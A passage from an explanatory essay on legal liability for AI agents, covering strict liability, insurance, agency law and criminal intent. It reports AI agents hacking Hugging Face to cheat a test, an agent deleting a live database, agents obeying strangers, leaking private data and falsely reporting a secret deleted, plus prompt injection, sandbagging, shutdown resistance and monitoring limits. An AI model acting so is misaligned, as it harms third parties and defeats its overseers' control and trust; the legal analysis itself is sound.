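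He is more worried that developers gain an advantage in court by releasing models for anyone to download, which makes attacks harder to trace. Negligence law partly offsets this advantage, because a jury may decide that the release was itself careless. Under strict liability the jury has no reason to consider whether the release was careless, so a developer that leaves less evidence pays damages less often.

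### A model bill and the CLAIM Act

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, the AI governance non-profit, offered state legislators a ready-made statute. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would declare the development, training and release of a frontier AI model to be an abnormally dangerous activity. Developers would be strictly liable if a model caused any of the following:

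- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months

The bill applies to developers that have carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, a number left in brackets for each state to set. The model must also be general-purpose and capable of causing harm on this scale. A developer couldn't defend itself by arguing that the model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly. If several developers had contributed to a model, the victim could claim full damages from any of them, and the developers would divide the cost according to how much each had contributed to the harm.

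Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) gives two main reasons for dropping the requirement to prove fault: some danger remains even with safeguards, and victims can't see the design and safety decisions developers make in private. The second reason supports making companies disclose evidence as much as it supports strict liability, and Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine would also address much of that problem.

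The thresholds avoid the question of which capabilities count as abnormal, but they create other problems. The deaths and injuries that count toward a threshold can come from one event or add up over a year, across all of a developer's models. Suppose hundreds of millions of people use a chatbot for medical advice, and in one year it saves 10,000 of them and kills 100 through plausible but mistaken diagnoses. The developer would be strictly liable for the deaths and would get no credit for the lives saved. With 99 deaths it would owe nothing under the bill, though victims could still sue for negligence. Ramakrishnan's objection about benefits therefore applies even to a law written for catastrophes.

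For models that anyone can download, liability would cover only reasonably foreseeable catastrophes within five years of release. This limit makes the developer's burden more predictable, but it could tempt a company to release a model openly rather than keep control of it.

Businesses that merely use a frontier model would be exempt from the new liability, and developers couldn't use contracts to pass the cost on to them. For catastrophes, this would settle whether the developer or the deployer pays, a question that has few precedents according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). Exempting deployers makes sense if only the developer can change the model, but less sense if a power company ignores its supplier's warnings and lets an AI agent run the grid unsupervised. Other laws might still make the power company pay.

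The Hugging Face intrusion fell far short of every threshold, except conceivably the one for infrastructure. A proposal in Congress addresses such cases more directly. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported on 7 October that Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts had drafted a bill to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers over harm caused by the developers' AI agents. Her news release on Targeted News Service gives the bill's full name as the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. Trahan released it as a discussion draft, so its terms could change a good deal before a vote.

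The biggest weakness in Hugging Face's case is that tort law seldom compensates losses like its own, so a secure right to sue might matter more to the company than whether the standard is strict liability or negligence. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported on 1 October that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy had proposed a narrower measure, civil and criminal liability for hacking by AI agents.

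On the day Trahan published her draft, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee proposed a separate framework for "catastrophic" risks from AI, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Catastrophes need separate treatment because making lawsuits easier doesn't help victims if the defendant can't pay.

### The judgment-proof problem

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed this difficulty in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it can't pay what a court would award. Suppose a company spends *x* on care, which leaves a probability *p(x)* of an accident that does harm *h*. Society is best off if the company keeps the total of these costs as low as possible:

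x + p(x) × h

But a company with assets *y* can't lose more than *y*. If it is strictly liable and thinks only about money, it will instead minimise

x + p(x) × min(h, y),

where min(h, y) means the smaller of the harm and the assets. It takes care as though the worst it could do to other people were to bankrupt itself.

Suppose a company worth $500 billion runs a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the company's own expected loss is only $50 million, because it can't pay more than $500 billion. If a safety measure could halve the risk for $200 million a year, it would be worth the cost to society, since it would reduce the expected harm by $500 million. But the company wouldn't buy it, because its own expected loss would fall by only $25 million.

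The Future of Life Institute's model bill imposes strict liability only for very large harms, which are the ones a company is least likely to be able to pay for. It would work well for an accident costing $5 billion, which a big developer could afford. For an accident costing $10 trillion, liability beyond the first $500 billion would change little, because the company couldn't pay it.

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law does better here. He imagines a developer choosing between a release with a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of damage and a more profitable one with a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion. If the developer owns less than $1 trillion and is strictly liable, either disaster would ruin it, so it may as well choose the more profitable release. Under negligence law, it might survive a disaster if it had chosen the safer release, because it would have some chance of persuading a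 jury that it was careful. He adds that a company's lawyers can use this chance to argue for more testing, and that their argument is weaker under strict liability.

The advantage is limited. In the $500 billion example, if a court would excuse any company that had spent the $200 million, spending it would remove the company's entire expected loss of $50 million, rather than half of it. The company would then be willing to pay up to $50 million instead of $25 million, which is still far less than $200 million.

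The same thing happens in Ramakrishnan's example of a developer with $5 billion and a possible $200 billion catastrophe. The basic safety programme costs $10 million and leaves a 1% risk of losing everything, so under strict liability its expected cost to the developer is $60 million, less than that of either better programme. If a court accepts the $50 million advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer will choose that one, because doing so removes its liability. If the court insists on the $200 million comprehensive programme, which is the right choice for society, the developer will choose the basic one instead. A demanding standard of care can therefore produce less safety than a moderate one when the defendant is too poor to pay for the harm.

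Real companies don't behave exactly like this. Managers may care about strangers or about their own reputations and lives, and may not calculate so coldly. They may also convince themselves that the risk is zero, and then no amount of liability would make them careful.

### Damages for near misses

Weil proposes making companies pay earlier, after accidents that are small enough for them to cover but suggest they have been running a much larger risk. In one of his examples, an AI system has trouble finding volunteers for a clinical trial and deceives or coerces people into taking part. Patients are hurt, and the company can compensate them. But the accident also shows that the company deployed a system it did not control, and the next such system might have done something far worse. Weil would let courts award punitive damages for that larger risk, even if nobody at the company had been malicious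 or reckless.

In the $500 billion example, the company ignores $950 million of the $1 billion in expected harm. Suppose a related accident, small enough for the company to pay for, has a 1% chance of happening each year. If the company had to pay $95 billion in punitive damages for that accident, on top of compensation, its expected cost would rise by 1% of $95 billion, or $950 million, which equals the harm it ignores.

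The effect on the company depends on what its safety measures do. These figures leave out the ordinary compensation for the smaller accident.

| Safety measure | Yearly saving for the company | Yearly reduction in expected catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|
| Halves both risks | $500 million | $500 million |
| Halves only the risk of the smaller accident | $475 million | Nothing |
| Halves only the risk of catastrophe | $25 million | $500 million |

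The company will now spend $200 million to halve both risks. But it will spend almost as much on a measure that prevents the embarrassing accident and leaves the catastrophe just as likely. It still won't spend $200 million on a measure that reduces only the risk of catastrophe.

A company could prevent an AI agent from breaking into computer systems during a test either by blocking its network connection or by making the model less likely to try to break into them. Only the second is likely to help much once the agent has a legitimate connection, but the company will choose the network block if it is cheaper.

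Weil replies by proposing to give more weight to accidents whose risk rises and falls closely with the risk of catastrophe. Economists call this relationship an elasticity. The elasticity is one if measures that cut the risk of an accident by 10% also tend to cut the risk of catastrophe by 10%, and zero if they leave the risk of catastrophe unchanged.

Suppose two kinds of accident each have a 1% yearly chance, with elasticities of 0.9 and 0.1. A court could divide the $95 billion in the same proportions, awarding $85.5 billion for the first kind and $9.5 billion for the second. Expected punitive damages are still $950 million a year, but halving only the second risk now saves the company just $47.5 million of that.

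This helps a court choose between different kinds of accident, but it helps less with a single kind that the company could prevent in two ways, like the break-in during a test. If companies would mostly respond by blocking the network, the elasticity is low, so the court should award less for such accidents and more for others, which works only if there are others. The court would also need to know how companies are likely to respond and the probabilities of two events that may never have happened. A regulator deciding how much safety to require would face some of the same uncertainty, but it can revise its rule when it learns more, while a company can't easily recover $95 billion it paid because of a bad estimate.

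Near misses also need to be frequent enough. If the related accident had less than about a 0.2% chance of happening each year, the damages needed to make up the missing $950 million would exceed the company's $500 billion, and the company would again be unable to pay in full.

People also have to find out about near misses, and at least two of the organisations that Claude models broke into hadn't noticed. If half of all near misses stayed hidden, courts would have to double the award to $190 billion to keep the same incentive. But a larger award would give developers a stronger reason to hide accidents. Liability already discourages them from looking for risks, and damages on this scale could discourage them much more. Weil's scheme probably needs a legal duty to report incidents, with penalties that apply whether or not anyone was hurt.

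American constitutional law is another obstacle. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards would be constitutional if they were ten or more times the compensation. At nine times, a $95 billion award would require more than $10 billion of compensation, and an accident that causes that much harm is too large to call a near miss. Weil's supporters could cite a 1993 case in which the court upheld punitive damages of more than 500 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm than it did. But that defendant had acted in bad faith, and the possible harm was only a few million dollars.

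The July intrusion, the best-known near miss so far, might not qualify for near-miss damages. Courts normally award punitive damages only to someone who has already won a claim, and Hugging Face may have no valid claim. If so, judges or legislators would have to give victims like Hugging Face a right to sue before near-miss damages could apply.

### Compulsory insurance

Legislators could also require AI companies to buy liability insurance, as most American states require of drivers. Weil and colleagues recommend this for certain uses of AI. A company would then have to pay an annual premium for a 1 in 10,000 risk that it might otherwise ignore for years. An insurer can also charge careful customers less, as car insurers do, and refuse to cover reckless ones.

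The nuclear industry is the usual precedent. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires American reactor operators to be able to pay for accidents. Each large plant must now carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country must contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, for a total of around $16 billion. Operators are not liable beyond that total, and Congress decides what to do about the rest.

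Each nuclear operator may have to pay for the others' accidents, so it has a reason to want them to be careful. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the industry set up its own body to inspect plants and compare their performance. A few large AI developers could do something similar. But nuclear operators also need a government licence and have to let government inspectors in, so it is hard to know how much of the industry's safety comes from insurance.

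The Act is a less encouraging precedent for very large harms. In Shavell's formula, a legal limit on liability has the same effect as a lack of assets, because the company ignores any harm beyond that limit. Japan chose unlimited liability instead, but required only ¥120 billion of cover for the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The 2011 accident there cost many times more, and the government had to fund the operator to keep it from collapsing.

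In principle, insurers could be good private overseers of AI agents. They have their own money at stake and can ask for evidence that a court would see only after an accident. An insurer might have refused to cover PocketOS until it moved its backups somewhere its AI agent couldn't delete them, or required OpenAI to monitor its hacking tests as a condition of cover. Both precautions were cheap, and an outsider could have checked them.

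Insurers are less likely to judge well whether a new model has a dangerous tendency. They usually set prices from records of past losses, and there are few records for AI agents and none for AI catastrophes. Insurers also prefer risks that mostly happen separately, such as house fires, but Weil and colleagues point out that many applications may rely on a single model, so one fault could hurt many customers at once.

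An insurer also has no financial reason to care about harm beyond its policy limit. In the $500 billion example, halving the risk is worth $200 million only if the company and its insurer can together pay $4 trillion. The world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, have less than $1 trillion of capital, and they also need it for hurricanes and earthquakes. Insurance could therefore give developers good reason to prevent harms of a few billion dollars, but it can't make them account for a $10 trillion harm. Weil and colleagues accept that some risks are uninsurable and recommend punitive damages for those.

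The two remedies are hard to combine. Some states, including California and New York, don't let companies insure themselves against punitive damages, because insurance would weaken the punishment. Weil's near-miss damages are meant to price a risk rather than punish, so legislators could reasonably exempt them. Without an exemption, insurers in those states would have no financial stake in the awards that are meant to account for the risk of catastrophe.

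Meanwhile, some insurers are moving to exclude AI harm from their policies. In January 2026 Verisk, a company that writes standard policy terms for American insurers, introduced optional wording for general business liability policies that excludes harm arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted a broader exclusion for some of its professional and management policies. Other insurers sell special cover for AI failures, but a business that relies on its general policy could find after an accident that it isn't covered for what its AI agent did.

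If nobody will sell the insurance a law requires, the law becomes a ban. At present, insurers may refuse to cover even harmless systems because they don't know how to price them. That weakens the argument that a company shouldn't be running a system if it can't convince any insurer to cover it. The Future of Life Institute's model bill avoids this problem by not requiring insurance, but compensation for victims then depends on what the developer owns.

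### When nobody is left to pay

Some of the disasters that worry AI safety researchers would destroy the courts as well as the defendant. If humans went extinct, or AI systems permanently took over government, nobody could sue and no insurer could pay, so a company's expected damages from such an event are zero. Its managers would have the same reason as everyone else to avoid the event, since they would die too, but no legal reason to weigh eight billion other lives.

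Damages for near misses are the only kind of liability that could cover human extinction, because courts would award them before it happened. But the damages needed would soon exceed what a company could pay. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at a little over $13 million when it evaluates safety rules. At that value, eight billion lives come to more than $100 quadrillion, so even a one-in-a-million yearly risk of extinction is an expected loss of about $100 billion a year. If a related accident had a 1% yearly chance, the damages for it would have to be around $10 trillion to cover that loss. A company worth $500 billion could cover a yearly extinction risk of only about 1 in 20 million. If the risk were higher, the company would again not have to pay for the excess.

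## Principals, legal agents and employers

An employer has to pay for harm a delivery driver carelessly causes on the job, even if it trained the driver well and maintained the van, but the injured person first has to show that the driver did something wrong. Several scholars want a similar rule for AI agents. A company would have to pay for harm caused by its AI agent's fraud or hacking, and the victim would not have to prove that the company was careless or that AI is as dangerous as explosives.

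The employer's rule is part of agency law, the law about people who act for others. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) finds that agency law and a similarly named economic theory both give a good description of the difficulties of governing AI agents, but that their usual remedies may work badly.

### What makes someone a legal agent

A legal agent is a person who agrees with a principal to act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. Lawyers do this for clients, and sales staff do it for companies. The relationship is fiduciary, which means the legal agent must put the principal's interests first.

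An AI agent acts on its user's behalf and is at least partly under the user's control, but it can't give legal consent because it isn't a legal person. In 2006, the American Restatement of Agency described computer programs as "at present" being "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Kolt reports an apparent consensus, with some dissent, that AI agents still aren't legal agents. Samir Chopra and Laurence White think the case for applying agency law gets stronger as AI agents become more autonomous. Simon Chesterman thinks agency law stops being useful at about the point where they gain that autonomy, because a principal isn't liable for acts beyond the legal agent's authority.

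A legal agent's actual authority covers what the principal has told the agent to do, and whatever is necessary to do it. Apparent authority covers what outsiders reasonably believe the legal agent may do because of the principal's own words or conduct. Suppose a company forbids its purchasing manager to spend more than $10,000 without approval, and she orders $20,000 of laptops from a supplier that doesn't know about the limit. The company has to pay the supplier, because it gave her a job in which such an order looks normal. It can then try to recover the money from her.

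Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, gives the example of a user who asks an AI agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than expected. If a human assistant had made the booking, the hotel could probably enforce it, since the user set no price limit. The hotel may not need agency law to enforce the AI agent's booking, because most American states have adopted a model law from 1999 under which software can make a contract for the person using it, even if no human has read the terms. But the user has no assistant to blame, and may have to argue with the company that supplied the software. A spending limit on the payment card would have been more useful than agency law or the model law.

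### Obedience, loyalty and disclosure

A legal agent must follow the principal's lawful instructions and stay within the authority the principal has given. Instructions are never complete, so the legal agent must also work out what the principal reasonably wants, and sometimes ask. In Kolt's example, a user gives an AI agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months, without specifying the website, the customers or the permitted sales methods.

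The duty of loyalty fills many of these gaps for human agents. They may not profit from the principal's business without consent, help the other side of a deal, compete with the principal, or use the principal's confidential information for themselves. A client therefore doesn't have to tell a lawyer not to sell the client's secrets. Kolt points out that translating such a duty for an AI agent is, on some level, the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to reliably pursue the aims people intend. A court can tell a developer that its AI agent should have been loyal, but agency law doesn't provide a way to make the agent loyal.

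Legal agents also have a duty of disclosure. They must make a reasonable effort to tell the principal what they know, or should know, that the principal would want to know. Kolt sees a difficulty in applying this duty to AI agents, because researchers can't yet reliably establish what an AI agent "knows" or whether it reports that knowledge accurately.

Kolt notes that the duty is still highly relevant because AI agents can already deceive and manipulate people, sometimes by strategically withholding information. Users can't ask for information if they don't know it is missing.

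An employee who thinks an assignment is wrong may be entitled to refuse it, but not to do it badly on purpose and claim to have made an honest effort. If an AI agent deliberately did poor work in this way, its developer might detect it by giving the agent matched tasks that differ only in their stated purpose and comparing the results, without having to establish what the agent knew. An ordinary customer, with only one task and one result, would probably conclude that the job was difficult.

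### The economist's version

Economists use "principal" and "agent" more loosely than lawyers do. Their principal-agent problem arises whenever one party relies on another who has different aims and better information. Company directors and shareholders are the classic example, although under the Restatement directors are not the shareholders' legal agents. The theory doesn't require consent or a right of control, so it covers AI agents whatever their legal status.

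In the simplest version, an employee can gain *g* by cheating, has a probability *p* of getting caught, and would then lose *L*. An employee who cares only about money will stay honest if

p × L > g.

A 1% chance of getting caught is enough to deter someone who could gain $500 by cheating but would lose a job worth $50,000. An employer therefore needs to do little checking when the job is worth keeping. If an AI agent has nothing it cares about losing, even certain detection won't deter it. Monitoring can then help only by catching the act in time to stop it or by showing the developer what to fix.

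### Pay, monitoring, dismissal and lawsuits

Employers offer commissions and bonuses so that their staff benefit from doing what the company wants. Kolt quotes Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey's remark that "robots don't necessarily care about money". The closest equivalent for an AI agent is the reward signal in training, which developers use to reinforce the behaviour they want. Like a badly designed bonus, a reward that produces good behaviour in the situations a developer has tried may produce bad behaviour in new ones. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to get a high score, much like a salesman on commission who forges orders.

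A developer might train an AI agent to value money of its own, so that someone could threaten to take it away. The philosopher Matthew Oliver objects that this would create the conflict of interest that agency law exists to control. Kolt adds that incentives often address the wrong failure, because they target disloyalty, such as a chief executive looting a company, while a customer-service AI agent that misstates company policy is usually just incompetent. That description was fair in January 2025, but the Hugging Face intrusion is harder to put down to incompetence, since the AI agents' written reasoning included remarks that the attack was probably outside their task.

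AI agents can act too quickly for a person to check everything they do. A person who checks one action a minute can check 480 in an eight-hour day, which is less than 5% of the work of an agent that takes 10,000 actions. Monitoring is even harder when many copies are running. Davis Wright Tremaine cites an investigation by METR, the AI evaluation organisation, which found that more than 1,200 AI agents had used the improvised message board before and during the Hugging Face intrusion, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files. One employee reading one of these a minute would need about 146 working days to read them all.

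Copying also helps the overseer. If one AI agent does something harmful once, a random check of 5% of its actions will probably miss it. If 100 copies each do the same thing once, the chance that the check includes at least one case is over 99%. Human employees seldom share a fault so exactly. Spot checks can therefore reveal an AI agent's bad tendencies quite well, though often after some copies have done damage, and only if the reviewer recognises the harmful action.

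Kolt thinks other AI agents could do some of the monitoring, since they can keep up with the AI agents they watch, but warns that they may share those agents' faults and make people too trusting. Unlike employers, developers can keep a complete log, read an AI agent's intermediate reasoning and run the same task many times under different conditions. But Kolt cautions that the written reasoning might not accurately reflect how the AI agent works.

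A principal can normally dismiss a legal agent by withdrawing the authority to act. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the company doing something comparable with a model meant for long tasks. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that earlier tests hadn't caught. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, worked on the model's behaviour and began monitoring whole sequences of actions. It also let users see and control more of what the model was doing, and then restored limited access.

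This was closer to suspension and retraining than to dismissal. Dismissing an employee removes their bad habits from the business, but switching off one copy of an AI agent leaves the same habits in every other copy. Retraining, however, can correct all the copies at once, which no employer can do with its staff. The threat of dismissal is less useful against an AI agent. It won't influence one that is indifferent to being switched off, and Kolt notes that one that isn't may resist. A business that depends on an AI agent may also find it too costly to stop using it.

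As a last resort, a principal can sue a disloyal human agent for damages and any secret profits. An AI agent has no money and can't be a defendant, so its user has to sue a company instead. PocketOS, whose AI agent deleted the company's live database, would have to seek compensation from the suppliers of the tool, the model or the cloud service, and its contracts with them may limit what they owe.

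### Treating the company as an employer

Under *respondeat superior*, an employer is liable for torts its employees commit within the scope of their employment. An act falls outside that scope if it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee didn't intend to serve any purpose of the employer. For example, a driver who speeds to finish a round on time is acting within the scope of employment, but one who takes the van to rob a bank is not.

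Ramakrishnan, who prefers negligence, argues that this rule fits AI agents badly. An agent sent to buy party supplies might start an unrelated conversation with a stranger and defraud them, and a court would have to stretch the idea of employment a long way to hold anyone liable. The rule also fails once a developer has published a model for anyone to download. The model then works for whoever is running it, just as a young man who gets job training from a charity doesn't remain the charity's employee.

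The rule can also direct attention to the wrong conduct. Suppose a model tells someone that a poisonous mushroom is edible because its developer gave it an unreliable database. The model may have behaved reasonably given that information, in which case the developer is not vicariously liable for its answer. Or suppose a developer wants to keep a dangerous hacking ability away from criminals, and could either train the model to refuse suspicious requests or have staff verify customers' identities. If the developer is liable for its model's lapses, it has some reason to prefer training the model even where verifying identities would work better.

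Ramakrishnan's second objection is about the baseline a court would use to judge whether an AI agent was careless. Mihailis Diamantis and others suggest using statistics, for example by comparing a diagnostic model's error rate with that of competent doctors. But if nearly all competent doctors come to rely on that model, its own error rate becomes the standard, and a court could never find it careless. General-purpose AI agents are even harder to judge, because no human profession provides an error rate for, say, a household assistant that runs every appliance and accidentally burns the house down. A court could compare the assistant with other AI agents, but Ramakrishnan sees no principled way to decide whether those should share its architecture, its computing power or its job.

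In the third objection, Ramakrishnan concedes that vicarious liability would help many of the victims whom negligence law leaves without a remedy, such as a customer defrauded by an AI agent. In another of his examples, a shop's "detention bot" locks in an innocent customer. Courts generally award damages for deliberate false imprisonment but not for the careless kind, and vicarious liability would make the developer liable for the bot's deliberate act, as an employer would be for an employee's. Ramakrishnan calls this a genuine advantage but an incomplete one, because the real fault may lie with an outside testing firm, a supplier of training data or a cloud company, none of which is plausibly the AI agent's principal. His proposed negligence duty could cover them too.

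Some scholars, including Anat Lior, favour the employer's rule. They could accept most of these criticisms and still keep the rule alongside negligence for the cases where it works best, which are acts that would be deliberate wrongs if a human did them. Judging such acts requires no baseline, and Ramakrishnan himself sees little conceptual difficulty in calling them intentional. Under the rule, Hugging Face would have to show only that OpenAI's AI agents did something that would be a tort if employees had done it, not that OpenAI should have stopped the test on 27 June. Under the duty Ramakrishnan proposes, Hugging Face would still have to prove carelessness, or at least rely on his malfunction doctrine.

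The scope of employment isn't much of an obstacle in that case either. The AI agents broke into Hugging Face to find answers to a test that OpenAI had set, so they were pursuing the assigned task, though in a way OpenAI would never have approved. Courts have held employers liable for people who strayed further from their work. In 1968 a federal appeals court held the US government liable after a drunken Coast Guard sailor, returning to his ship at night, opened some valves and flooded the dry dock it was in. Judge Henry Friendly reasoned that an enterprise should pay for accidents characteristic of its activities, and break-ins are surely characteristic of testing AI models' hacking ability.

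The employer analogy is much less attractive for ordinary users. It would make the Australian who wanted a place in a full fitness class liable for the hacking that the AI agent allegedly did to get it, because the hacking served the user's purpose, even though the user had little chance to foresee or observe it. A better comparison is hiring a plumber. The customer usually isn't liable for the plumber's torts, because a customer doesn't control how an independent contractor does the work. A subscriber to an AI service looks more like the plumber's customer, and the company that runs the service looks more like the plumber's employer. The company would then bear some of the cost of its customers' badly worded requests, but unlike any single customer, it can see patterns in those requests across many users.

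### What courts have done

Courts have so far resolved cases without deciding whether software can be a legal agent. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer booked flights after a grandmother's death, relying on the airline's chatbot, which said the customer could claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The airline's rules didn't allow this. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites the case for its rejection of Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The British Columbia tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and held that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate.

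The customer won about C$650 in damages. A small-claims tribunal's decision doesn't bind other courts, but this one shows how a tribunal can decide such a case under ordinary negligence law, without asking what a reasonable chatbot would have said.

*Mobley v. Workday* applies agency law to a software supplier. Many employers use Workday's tools to screen job applications. Derek Mobley, who says he was turned down for more than 100 jobs, alleged that the screening discriminated by race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let him proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, since they had allegedly given it part of their traditional job of rejecting candidates. This theory avoids the problem of consent because the alleged agent is a company rather than its software. It also makes the supplier answer for a decision it might otherwise have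 blamed on its customers. The judge hadn't found that anyone discriminated, only that the claim could go ahead.

The largest case arising from the 2026 incidents is also about a company's own conduct. According to Blycha and colleagues, California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it had endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety. Both allegations concern what people at OpenAI did and said, so if the state can prove them, it does not need to treat the AI agents as employees.

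### Whose orders count

In the Air Canada case, one company offered the chatbot and benefited from it. An AI agent, however, may follow tendencies its developer trained into it, its deployer's standing instructions, a user's requests and text from strangers. Strangers can hide commands in a web page or an email in the hope that an AI agent will obey them, which is known as prompt injection.

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, tested whose orders AI agents obey. They set up six AI agents using OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to tools such as email. Four ran on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an owner, who was supposed to be in charge, and its own virtual computer, on which it could run commands and edit its own operating instructions. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the AI agents by email and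 on the chat service Discord, and many tried to cause trouble.

The AI agents did most of what strangers asked if it didn't look openly harmful. Two of them listed, created and transferred files for a researcher who wasn't their owner and gave no reason for the requests. Another researcher claimed to be short of time and got an AI agent called Ash to hand over a list of 124 emails, with senders and subjects. When asked, Ash also gave the full text of nine emails unrelated to the researcher. An AI agent called Jarvis refused to give out a social security number from an email, but when asked for the whole email, it supplied the number along with bank and medical details. The owner and the details were fictional.

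Ash also agreed to keep a stranger's secret from its owner. The stranger then pressed it to delete the email containing the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it wiped its local email setup, which its owner had spent a long time getting to work, and reported that the secret was gone. The owner could still see the email on the provider's website. A human assistant who did this would have breached the duties of obedience, loyalty and disclosure.

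The study can't show how often such failures happen, because the researchers were only looking for examples. The software was also at an early stage, and the AI agents did refuse some requests, including ones to forge emails and tamper with data. But the results are a serious problem for any law that starts by identifying the principal, since the AI agents often behaved as though whoever was speaking to them was in charge.

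When the agent is human, agency law is clear that a stranger can't acquire authority by claiming it, because even apparent authority has to come from something the principal said or did. The researcher who obtained the 124 emails was therefore never Ash's principal, and in a real case would be the obvious person to sue. But strangers who trick AI agents will often be impossible to find. The owner could have given Ash access to fewer emails, and the developer could have trained the model to check who was asking. Shapira and colleagues leave open how to divide responsibility between the owner and the developer. Negligence law can at least compare what each could have done, which is more useful here than trying to identify a single employer.

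Sometimes there are too many legitimate principals. One company may supply the AI agents on both sides of a negotiation and so serve the buyer and the seller at once. A human agent would normally need informed consent from both sides, but Kolt points out that getting specific consent from thousands or millions of users would be highly impractical.

AI agents can also pass work to one another. A human agent may normally appoint a subagent only if they have reason to believe the principal consents, or in an emergency when the principal cannot be reached. An AI agent can create helpers in moments, and those helpers may have much more information about the task than the human who started it. In the Hugging Face intrusion, one AI agent went ahead after another told it to, though neither had authority to approve an attack. People would not normally mistake such a message from a colleague of equal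 rank for permission.

### Attaching a name to an AI agent

Some of this confusion would be easier to sort out if every AI agent had a reliable record of who was behind it. Kolt supports identifiers that show when an AI agent is involved in a transaction, along with logs and real-time tracking of what it does. Shapira and colleagues mention that the US standards agency, NIST, made the identity and authorisation of AI agents a priority in February 2026.

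Blycha and colleagues argue that existing identification systems can confirm that an AI agent has permission to open a file, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether the person who gave the permission had the right to do so. They propose an independent registry that would tie each AI agent to one or more identified legal persons. Software would check each act against machine-readable legal terms as it happened, and revoking the registration would end the agent's authority.

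The proposal would suit businesses whose AI agents trade with one another, since each side could refuse to deal with an unregistered agent. It would help less with intrusions like the July attack, which Hugging Face announced without knowing whose AI agents had carried it out, because AI agents using stolen credentials have no reason to present their own. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that some participants will stay outside the system and that it still needs to be tested in practice.

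A bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would create a narrower register. He introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, and cited the incident when presenting his AI proposals. The bill is mainly about competition. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, it would let people send an AI agent of their choice to shop or manage their accounts on large online platforms, which would have to give the agent fair access. Companies offering such agents would first have to register with the Federal Trade Commission and could lose their registration for misconduct.

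The bill would also impose what the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) calls "fiduciary-like legal obligations". Under the June discussion draft, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), an AI agent could not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause the user reasonably foreseeable harm, or act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It would have to protect the user's data, keep real-time records and act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. It would need the user's specific permission before handing its authority to another company's AI system. Users could not waive these protections.

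The draft placed the duties on the AI agent itself, which raises a question about legal status that is part of the wider debate over giving AI agents duties. In practice, the provider would have to take "reasonable measures" to make its AI agents comply, and the commission could attribute a "pattern or practice" of violations to the provider. This is much weaker than an employer's liability, for which a single wrong by one employee is enough. It is closer to negligence, except that a regulator brings the case instead of the injured person.

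Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* objects that the conditions for such duties don't exist yet. An AI agent would need to be able to work out what is in a particular consumer's interests, and the consumer would need to be able to understand what the agent was doing. The required records would help the consumer understand, but someone who delegated the shopping to save time may not want to read them.

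Davis Wright Tremaine identifies a more basic gap. The bill doesn't settle when an AI agent's actions legally bind its user, or who bears the loss if the agent exceeds its authority. The user with the expensive hotel room would have a right to a loyal AI agent but wouldn't know who had to pay for the room.

The draft's duties also protect only the user. An AI agent that hacked a booking system to get its user into a fitness class might have served that user faithfully, at the expense of the person it removed. Kolt warns about this kind of loyalty and wants AI agents to consider wider interests too. Human agents face a simpler limit, because a lawyer's or employee's duty to obey covers only lawful instructions. Someone who breaks into a computer for an employer is liable along with the employer.

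## Intent, and crimes that no person intended

An employee who broke into Hugging Face to cheat on a test would be guilty of a crime, and prosecutors would prove it partly by showing what the employee knew and wanted. When a company's AI agent breaks in, perhaps nobody at the company knew about the break-in or wanted it. This is a problem for prosecutors and for some plaintiffs, because several torts also depend on the wrongdoer's state of mind.

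### Four states of mind

American lawyers usually distinguish four guilty states of mind, following a model criminal code from 1962.

| State of mind | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Wanting the result | A trader tells an AI agent to break into a rival's server |
| Knowledge | Being practically certain of the result, whether or not one wants it | A hospital manager sees that an AI agent is overcharging the government and leaves it running |
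| Recklessness | Knowing of a serious, unjustified risk and ignoring it | An engineer sees AI agents escaping from a hacking test and lets the test continue |
| Negligence | Failing to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed | An engineer never checks whether the test has an internet connection |

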